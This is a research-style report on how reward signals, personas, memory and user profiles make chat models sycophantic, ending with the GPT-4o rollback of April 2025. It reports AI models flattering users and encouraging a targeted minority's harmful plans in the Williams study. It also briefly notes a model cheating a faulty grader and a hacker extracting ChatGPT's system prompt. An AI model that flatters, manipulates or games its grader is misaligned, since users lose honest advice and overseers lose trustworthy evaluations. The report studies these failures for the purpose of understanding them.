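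A reward model that bases its scores mostly on the user's earlier mood gives similar scores to every answer the chatbot could write next. It therefore predicts reactions well across conversations but distinguishes poorly between better and worse answers to the same message, and training depends on that comparison. Meta's correlation of 0.95 does not rule this out, because it was calculated from average scores for different versions of the chatbot.

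After one failed experiment, the *CharacterFlywheel* developers kept these predictions only as extra scores for ranking sampled answers, then trained on the best ones. This still favours answers that attract reactions, though other scores also affect the ranking. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different time spans instead of one reaction, so developers can see which behaviour is driving a score and penalise it if necessary.

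### A shared reward can still single people out

Even when a pooled reward gives all users the same model, that model can still treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the conversations.

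When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and gave good ratings to answers that supported their plans. The model gave safe advice at first but learned within a few rounds of training to encourage these users.

Few real users would rate a therapist that way, so the researchers then made most of the simulated users reward sound advice. When only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model still learned to encourage those users while advising everyone else appropriately.

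This happens because a reward depends on the prompt, and a prompt can reveal who wrote it. Suppose that 2% of users score agreement one point above candour, and the other 98% score it one point below. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, candour scores 0.96 points higher on average, so training favours it. If something in the conversation identifies the 2%, agreement scores one point higher on their prompts, regardless of how the other 98% rate it. In the main experiment, the background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when it suggested neither.

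The experiment shows that a small minority of users is enough to cause this effect if the model can recognise them. It cannot show how often real feedback would do so, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed their ratings to reward harmful answers. Meta's heart model read up to ten earlier turns of conversation, which could contain many clues about the user. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate model for each user, because the model would no longer need such clues.

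### How a chosen personality reached users who had not chosen it

ChatGPT has offered users a choice of personalities. For one called Nerdy, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful, wise mentor who was passionate about knowledge and punctured pretension. OpenAI trained models to follow these instructions using a reward for the Nerdy style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the models' growing use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins back to that reward.

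OpenAI first noticed the habit after launching GPT-5.1, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose further with GPT-5.4. By then, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that mentioned neither. The Nerdy reward gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. Goblins had what this report calls a positive reward gap, although nobody had decided to reward them. Perhaps creature metaphors were common among the playful answers meant to be rewarded, but OpenAI does not explain why the creature answers scored higher or say how large the gap was.

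The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to answers without them. During training, OpenAI tracked mentions in answers given with and without the instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had gone from 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.05% of the others. Training would produce roughly this pattern if it multiplied the odds of a rare behaviour by the same factor on every prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test that explanation more directly, but OpenAI does not report one.

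The goblin habit was an unwanted behaviour that grew, rather than a wanted one that disappeared, and it is not a form of sycophancy. But if a reward for an encouraging personality made corrections rarer, the same kind of transfer could reduce corrections for people who had never selected that personality.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why some habits spread and others don't. They used SFT to teach two small open models four behaviours, including goblin mentions and sycophancy, under 15 system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). For sycophancy, they trained the models to praise users who proposed correct solutions, then measured how often the models confirmed incorrect ones.

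They measured how narrowly each behaviour had been learned by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. They also compared the models' internal activations under each prompt with their default activations, meaning those under no special instructions. Behaviours spread more widely to other prompts when the training prompt produced activations close to the default. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

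Zhao and colleagues then reduced that distance by training a model with a "playful mentor" prompt to answer ordinary web text as it would have without the prompt. This made the sycophancy they later taught it under the same prompt less specific to that personality. The difference between the rate of sycophancy under the prompt and the rate elsewhere fell from 26 percentage points to 5.6.

If this holds for large chat models, a friendly, supportive personality may be riskier than an eccentric one, because it is closer to how the assistant already behaves. This extrapolates from SFT on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the paper's one reinforcement learning experiment, a model learned to cheat a faulty grader on programming tasks under a single system prompt. It then cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt, 42% under the default, and 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating.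 So habits learned from a reward can also appear under prompts that weren't used in training.

### Passing a habit to the next model

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. OpenAI had since removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

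OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. A reward makes a habit more common in the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers then reuse some of those answers as SFT examples or preference data, and a model trained on them starts out with the habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

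The same loop could gradually reduce a behaviour that developers want. Suppose each round of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of correcting the coffee founder by two-thirds, and each new model first learns from examples that match the previous model's final correction rate. That rate would fall from 40% to 31% in the first model, 23% in the second and 16% in the third. If developers instead started each model with the original examples, every model would end at 31%.

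Comparing checkpoints would show only part of this. In the third model, corrections fall from 23% to 16% during reinforcement learning, but most of the loss since the first SFT model happened before that stage. SFT would appear to have caused the low starting rate, although the SFT examples inherited it from earlier rewards. Yang and colleagues' caution about SFT data written by other trained models applies here.

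A missing correction is also harder to find than a mention of goblins. OpenAI could search its data for a list of words, but no such search would reveal that a rewrite of the founder's pitch left out a correction.

### When a judge's instructions reward agreement

To reward a style or value, developers often have another language model score it against a written set of criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for pleasant qualities such as empathy and courtesy can make a model more sycophantic.

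To choose the qualities, they began with 3,602 values and groups of values from a study of real conversations, and asked a language model how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. They narrowed the list to 200 likely candidates and asked the model which of two answers a judge devoted to each value would prefer in 20 test scenarios. From the 50 values most likely to lead a judge to prefer the sycophantic answer, they picked 20 that covered a range of mechanisms.

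Another model then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded sycophancy without naming it. The supportiveness rubric had the judge reward answers that validate the user's views and penalise those that challenge them. The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had an opposite rubric, such as one that rewarded honest, critical assessment instead of supportiveness.

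Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with each of the 40 rubrics and with a neutral one, using GRPO for 1,000 steps. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and a larger language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. They tested the resulting models on SycoDrift with their usual grader, without giving it the training rubrics.

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
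| Emphasises the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite (average of 20) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the model trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained on its opposite. The average difference was 2.95 percentage points, and the largest was 5.98, for supportiveness. The average had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

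The headline difference overstates what happens when a developer adds a pleasant value, because about a third of it comes from the opposite rubrics, which explicitly rewarded correction. Compared with the neutral rubric, emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement by two points. The consistency across 20 values is impressive, but the experiment covers one small model with a high rate of inappropriate agreement even under the neutral rubric. The rubric was also the only reward. A developer would normally combine it with others, which might or might not protect corrections.

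The choice of values matters even more. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, comparing the effect of emphasising each value with that of emphasising its opposite. The difference was positive for some values, such as context-awareness, whose rubric rewarded answers that fitted the user's apparent worldview. It was negative for others, such as data responsibility, whose rubric penalised answers that confirmed false information to please the user.

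The main experiment therefore shows that a rubric can teach sycophancy, but not that rubrics for human values usually do. A developer can at least read a rubric before training and remove a line that penalises disagreement. With hearts, the criteria are implicit in users' reactions, so Meta had to train the models and inspect their answers to learn what it had rewarded.

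## Memory and user profiles at the time of use

A model can become more sycophantic without further training. Suppose a chatbot gains a memory feature. The next time the coffee founder asks for help with her pitch, the model also reads a note that she has left her job to start the company and finds criticism discouraging. It now corrects the December figure less often. This would not be erosion, because only the prompt has changed. Whenever sycophancy rises after a change to a personalised product, the cause could therefore be user context rather than the reward.

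### How memories reach the model

*Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models with memory, divides a memory system into three steps. The system extracts snippets from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and formats them for the prompt. Many products appear to skip the retrieval step. System prompts extracted from commercial chatbots, cited in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggest that these chatbots usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation.

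When a model receives the text of the memories $M$ along with the user's question $q$, it draws its answer from $\pi(y \mid M, q)$ instead of $\pi(y \mid q)$. The two distributions can differ widely even though the same weights produce both.

Memory may push answers towards agreement partly because it can contain the user's opinion. Yao and colleagues found that base models already lean towards an answer that the user names, and a stored belief can have the same effect when the user hasn't mentioned it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 200 neutral questions, each paired with memories revealing a relevant belief or trait. The median failure rate across 18 models was over 97%. That figure isn't an estimate of how often memory causes sycophancy in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for questions that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers was sycophantic.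 But the models failed far less often on the same questions without the memories.

Some influence from memory is legitimate, as it is with beliefs that users state themselves. If the notes about the founder recorded that she had run a similar subscription for five years and lost almost no customers, the model should take her forecast more seriously. But a note that she dislikes criticism is not evidence about how many customers will cancel.

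### Two weeks of real conversations

Most tests of memory rely on invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 38 American students. The students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions for about two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each.

The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The paper calls overly agreeable or flattering answers agreement sycophancy. A GPT-4o judge counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done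 anything wrong. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

The table shows the rate of agreement sycophancy without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of user context.

| Model | Rate without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
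| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, even though it can't have contained more information about the student. Jain and colleagues suggest that the wording around the profile may be responsible, because their memory prompt also instructed the model to personalise its answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of that instruction.

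Some of the increase was unrelated to the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figures are the least reliable because many long contexts made that model produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude them.

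The changes are also coefficients from a regression that lets the effect of context vary with the student's gender and politics, so each one strictly describes students who were neither men nor liberals. The adjustments for men and for liberals were not significant, but with only 38 participants the study could have missed moderate differences. For the same reason, the result for GPT 5.1 does not rule out a small effect.

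Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, in which an answer excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. Two of the models explained policies on ten political topics, with and without access to a student's conversations, and the student rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversations alone made no significant difference, but the match was closer when the model could infer the student's politics. Compared with cases where the model made no inference, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the student judged the inference very accurate.

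A model apparently needs to know what a user believes to mirror their beliefs, but it can tell someone they did nothing wrong without knowing anything about them. However, the ratings measure how closely a response matches the user's views, and a policy explanation that suits a student's politics can still be accurate and fair.

### Meta's test of matched and mismatched profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues controlled the context more tightly, giving 14 models the SycoDrift messages under 13 conditions with reasoning modes turned off. The conditions differed in whether the model received a one-paragraph user profile and whether a conversation of about 32,000 tokens came before the message.

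With no conversation, a profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, from about 21.6% to 28.5%. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The small increases may partly reflect the measure, because some models almost never agreed inappropriately to begin with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these models often became more agreeable on the seven-point scale without crossing the threshold for inappropriate agreement, for example by moving from a soft challenge to a neutral answer.

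A mismatched profile, describing someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity, raised the rate by only 0.35 points, and the confidence interval included zero. So the matched profile's effect didn't come simply from adding a description of a person to the prompt. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence that a profile's content matters. When they reversed the preference stated in a user's profile, 94.8% of the answers they tested switched to the opposite side.

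The matched profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. The table shows percentage-point changes in inappropriate agreement relative to the message alone.

| Conversation before the message | Without profile | With matched profile | Added by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +6.97 | +6.97 |
| Unrelated technical questions | −1.45 | +2.42 | +3.87 |
| The same user's conversations | +1.70 | +3.53 | +1.82 |

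The model may attend less to a profile that is 32,000 tokens away. A conversation from the same user may also contain much of what the profile would add. The experiment shows that the effect shrinks but can't show how much each explanation contributes.

The technical conversation lowered the rate slightly, so length alone doesn't explain why the user's own conversations raised it. Information about the user doesn't explain it either, since someone else's conversations raised the rate by 2.2 points, slightly more than the user's own. A mixture with only a tenth of its tokens from the user's conversations raised it by 2.4 points. These conversations include earlier replies from an assistant, so the models may have continued in the same sociable style, though the researchers didn't test this.

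Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak evidence that profiles increase inappropriate agreement more when they suggest that the user wants agreement. They had two language models score how strongly each profile suggested this. For each standard deviation increase in that score, the profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by a further 1.07. The analysis was not planned in advance, and the messages themselves differed between users with high and low scores.

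### Three kinds of sycophancy from memory

Both experiments supplied context directly, whereas in *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems that select what the model reads. They call the inappropriate use of personal information over-personalisation, and divide it into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. It is irrelevance when a model mentions the founder's coffee business after she asks about the weather, and repetition when it brings up coffee in every answer.

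The benchmark tests sycophancy about facts, values and memories. A model is sycophantic about facts when it accepts a false statement connected with the user's profile, and about values when it takes the user's side in a moral or social dilemma regardless of the circumstances. It is sycophantic about memories when it confirms something that isn't in its memory, such as a conversation about cancellation rates that the founder never had.

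The researchers built the memories from long dialogues between pairs of speakers, treating one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. They scored resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The table compares three of their models without memory and with four memory methods, and each range covers the scores for all four methods.

| Model | Facts, without and with memory | Values, without and with memory | Memories, without and with memory |
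|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81; 38–44 | 83; 43–51 | 68; 22–27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89; 56–62 | 88; 56–67 | 26; 14–17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92; 52–60 | 94; 50–60 | 37; 17–27 |

The last column shows that all three models became more likely to confirm false memories when they had access to the user's history. This is surprising, because the history should make it easier to notice that an event is missing from it. Similar but irrelevant memories may make the invented one seem plausible.

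The memory systems retrieved entries even when they were irrelevant to the question, and the models gave memory tokens more than twice as much attention as tokens from the question. The attention result is only suggestive, because a token can receive a lot of attention without determining the answer. *OP-Bench* concludes that simple retrieval causes less over-personalisation than more elaborate systems, but this does not hold consistently for sycophancy. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, simple retrieval scored 39 on facts, within the range of the other three methods.

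Switching memory off would remove these losses, but also the benefits of memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires. The founder's preferred tone is useful for the pitch, her old sales forecast may need updating, and her belief that nobody cancels shouldn't affect the model's estimate.

### Separating the model from its context

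Suppose a company releases a new model and a memory feature in the same month, and inappropriate agreement rises from 20% to 35%. Ordinary monitoring cannot show which change was responsible, because it compares the old model without memory to the new model with memory. Running both models on the same questions, with and without user context, would separate the two effects. OpenAI mentioned memory when it explained the April 2025 update, so this comparison is relevant to that case too.

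The table gives three sets of invented results, all of which would look the same in ordinary monitoring.

| Source of the rise | Old model, no context | Old model, with context | New model, no context | New model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 20% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Training | 20% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Mostly the combination | 20% | 22% | 21% | 35% |

If $s$ is the rate of inappropriate agreement, the interaction between training and context is

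$$I = \big(s_{\text{new, context}} - s_{\text{new, none}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{old, context}} - s_{\text{old, none}}\big).$$

The interaction is zero in the first two rows. In the third it is 12 points, because context adds 14 points to the new model's rate and only 2 to the old model's. Either returning to the old model or switching off memory would remove most of the rise.

The size of the interaction between model and context depends on the scale. Suppose context doubles the odds of agreement in both an old model and a new one. The old model would rise 4.5 percentage points, from 5% to 9.5%, and the new model would rise 16 points, from 30% to 46%. The interaction is large in percentage points but zero in log-odds. Percentage points are a better guide to how many users get bad answers, while log-odds are a better guide to whether training changed the model's response to context or only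 its starting rate.

Testers should also give the old and new models identical memories, transcripts and instructions to personalise. If each model writes its own memories, the old one might record that the founder "expects no cancellations" and the new one that she "has no cancellations", and their answers would then differ partly because their notes differed. Testers could add a mismatched profile and unrelated text as controls, as Meta did.

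Wang and colleagues used a similar design to test 13 models with a user profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither. On a five-point scale of resistance to sycophancy, profiles lowered the score by 2.08 and retrieved conversations by 0.56. Together they lowered it by 2.31, less than the sum of their separate effects (2.64). The judge scored how far an answer moved towards the user's preferences compared with a general answer. This measure is broader than inappropriate agreement.

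None of these studies tests one model with and without user context at different stages of its training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning checkpoints only without user context, and used other models to test profiles. Jain and colleagues included two OpenAI models, GPT 4.1 Mini and GPT 5.1, but these differ in far more than one stage of training.

### How training can increase sensitivity to context

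An interaction could arise whenever the reward depends on who the user is. Suppose the fine-tuned model agrees with the coffee founder in 20% of its answers, with or without a note in its context that she dislikes criticism. Suppose also that a reward model trained on users' reactions has learned that people with such notes prefer agreement. It scores agreement 0.3 higher than disagreement when the note is present and 0.1 lower when it is absent. In the ideal solution with $\beta = 5$, agreement rises to 53% with the note and falls to 13% without it.

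The problem appears only when the new model is tested with the note, and the reward caused it. Testing the new model without user context would show that training had made it more candid, while testing the old model with the note would show that the note was harmless. Agreement rose from 20% to 53% on the same prompt, so the accompanying loss of corrections counts as erosion, even though switching off memory would hide it. Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern with their simulated users.

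Training a model to make better use of memories might also increase its sensitivity. If raters reward answers that refer to the founder's circumstances and preferences, the model could learn to give her beliefs too much weight as well. Across the 18 models in *PersistBench*, however, the correlation between failures to use helpful memories and sycophancy failures was only −0.25, which is weak evidence that better memory use comes with more sycophancy. Gemini 3 Pro failed 4% of the helpful-memory tests and all of the sycophancy tests, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% and 87.5%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy failure rate, 59%, and failed 23% of the helpful-memory tests. These models were trained differently, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one developer rewarded the use of memory more strongly.

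## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included a new reward and changes to memory, so either could have contributed to the sycophancy that followed. Most of the public evidence comes from two posts OpenAI published within days of withdrawing the update, and from later newspaper reports based on interviews with OpenAI employees.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI had used GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 and had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

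*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the version it released. The New York Times report draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

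OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but users soon complained about flattery. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Fortune.

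By then, users had posted some striking answers from ChatGPT. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people who had ever lived. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, quotes the reply: "you might actually be closer to that than you realize". Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes its answer to another user, who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

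Screenshots like these can't show how often the model behaved this way, because some users were baiting it and people tend to post the strangest answers they get. A Verge editor who entered the message about medication and radio signals got a more measured reply, according to a copy of the outlet's report on techyes. The difference could be due to chance, the two users' saved ChatGPT memories, or the editor testing the model after OpenAI had changed the system prompt. OpenAI's own admission is better evidence that the model had changed, though neither of its posts gives a rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update.

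### What OpenAI said had gone wrong

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin".

In its second post, published on 2 May, OpenAI says that each of the changes had looked beneficial individually. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

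OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It also says it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

The post leaves out what the primary signal measured and how fresher data could have weakened it. New example answers in that data could have made the model more flattering before reinforcement learning began, and new prompts could have changed what the model learned from the rewards.

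This explanation resembles the earlier worked example of dilution, but neither post gives the reward weights or any ablation (retraining the model without one of the changes to see what that change contributed). Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes. Later newspaper reports don't include weights or ablations either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several OpenAI teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but they don't say what the teams measured.

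### Whether training wore candour away

If the primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, then the model's candour depended on that reward each time OpenAI trained a new version, and the April recipe gave it less influence. This differs from the simplest account of a loss in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns candour from example answers and the rewards then weaken it.

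Suppose that the SFT model flatters users in 30% of its answers, and that only the primary signal affects flattery. In March, that signal cuts the rate to 5%. If the April recipe halves the signal's influence, the rate under the ideal solution is 13%. Users would see flattery more than double from one version to the next, but this isn't erosion, because reinforcement learning reduced flattery both times.

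Alternatively, the SFT model may have flattered users in only 5% of its answers, and the April rewards may have raised the rate to 13%. This would be erosion, and users would notice the same change. Testing the April SFT checkpoint alongside the finished model would distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

Whether a weaker primary signal can fully explain the rise in flattery depends on where the April training started. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, and its general description of post-training begins with a base model and SFT, which fits the first case. If OpenAI instead continued reinforcement learning from the March model, a weaker primary signal can't be the whole explanation, because a signal that still favours candour even slightly would push flattery below 5% in the ideal solution. For flattery to rise instead, something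 else in the training must have encouraged it.

### Dilution, or a reward for agreement

Even if OpenAI started again from SFT, diluting the primary signal couldn't raise flattery above its rate after SFT. In the example, removing the signal altogether leaves the model at 30%. A higher rate would require a reward that favours flattery. OpenAI cites both a weakened primary signal and ratings that sometimes favour agreement, but doesn't say which mattered more.

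Others put more of the blame on user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that users liked flattery too much. Georgetown Law reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated feedback. These explanations don't rule out dilution, because increasing user feedback's share of the total reward reduces the share of every other signal.

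Thumbs ratings probably reward agreement directly, since the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, as saying that this arrangement probably produces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may share the user's mistake, which would make them more likely to reward agreement with it. Meta's experiment with hearts showed that a modest weight on users' reactions can visibly change a model's manner, though Meta didn't measure sycophancy.

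Georgetown Law calls what happened reward hacking. That term fits poorly if users sincerely rated answers they enjoyed, because the model would then have learned what they rewarded without exploiting a loophole.

Lambert instead proposes overoptimisation as the cause. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings from single answers, rather than comparing pairs as is usual, and that this reward model was too easy to exploit. He argues that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning always optimises the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, since weights and reward gaps also matter, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models that learned to be brief at almost any weight fit his argument.

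On his account, the harm would come late in training, as it does with overoptimisation generally. A reward that favoured ordinary agreement would instead increase sycophancy from the first updates. Saved checkpoints from the April run could show which happened.

Two retraining experiments could help show whether the thumbs signal increased sycophancy by diluting the primary signal or by directly rewarding agreement. In the first, OpenAI would replace the thumbs signal with one of the same weight and spread that is unrelated to agreement. If sycophancy still rose, dilution would be enough to explain it. In the second, OpenAI would keep the thumbs signal but restore the primary signal's full influence on each update. If sycophancy rose in that case, it would mean that the thumbs signal rewarded agreement strongly enough to overcome the primary signal.

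### A model that was already sycophantic

Newspaper reports suggest that GPT-4o behaved badly before April, although OpenAI's account could give the impression that the problem began then. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted, traces the training on user preferences back to the model's early versions. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

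Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained heavily on these signals were no better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for one of two models' answers. Engineers therefore kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

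This makes it less clear what was new in April. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs ratings for the first time, since it had collected them for years. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the case, also treats the use of these ratings as new. But OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as one of the user signals the company uses to teach its models, as though this were routine. Perhaps the company had previously used the ratings in another way, such as selecting training examples, and made them a separate reward only in April. In any case, users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before the update.

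Signs of trouble also appeared before April. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. After the rollout, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. One of them was GG, the late March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima describes the restored model as still sycophantic.

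The primary reward therefore limited sycophancy only in comparison with what came next. Sycophancy could have built up gradually over several updates and still looked like a sudden failure in April, because the same change in the odds of flattery adds more percentage points to a higher rate than to a very low one. None of these reports compares GG and HH on the same prompts, so the size of the April increase remains unknown.

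Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH, the April update, was the default for only a few days, so its change in rewards can't account for all of these cases, and the reporting can't show how much any version contributed to a particular crisis.

### The system prompt, memory and intent

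Other explanations attribute the sycophancy to the system prompt rather than the rewards. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt during the episode and again after the rollback. The first prompt told the model to adapt to the user and "try to match the user's vibe". The second told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, also said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

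The prompt probably contributed. OpenAI says it changed the prompt on Sunday night to mitigate much of the problem quickly. But an instruction to stop flattering can suppress a habit learned from the rewards, so an improvement after the change doesn't show that the old prompt was the cause. OpenAI later replaced the whole model, which suggests that it didn't consider the new prompt sufficient. Running HH and GG with both prompts would separate the effects, as in the earlier comparison of models with and without user context, but OpenAI has released no such results.

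The role of memory is harder to assess. Willison, who already distrusted the feature, suspected that it had played some part. Lambert interprets OpenAI's hedge to mean that memory made sycophancy worse for some users and changed nothing for most. That could be true even if the average effect was too small to detect. The later experiments with profiles found that effects varied widely between models. The sources on the April update report no test of HH with memory switched off.

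According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that developers had deliberately trained ChatGPT to flatter people because users reacted badly to honest descriptions of their personalities. He also said that the flattery remained even with memory disabled. If he is right, at least some sycophancy was an intended result of training and didn't depend on memory. But his account concerns ChatGPT's flattery in general and doesn't explain why it became so much worse in April.

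Lambert notes that a surprising number of respected people in AI also believed the April change was intentional. He disagrees, and attributes it to an error in training and evaluation. He says user retention wasn't a concern in his conversations with people who train models' behaviour at several companies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries complicate this account, later reporting that by April 2025 OpenAI's product team was treating the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success. If flattery brings people back, choosing the version they return to most will favour flattery, even if nobody intended it.

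### Why the review missed it

OpenAI checked the update with offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, safety tests, hands-on trials by expert staff, and small A/B tests. Lambert estimates that these produced hundreds of separate signals. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

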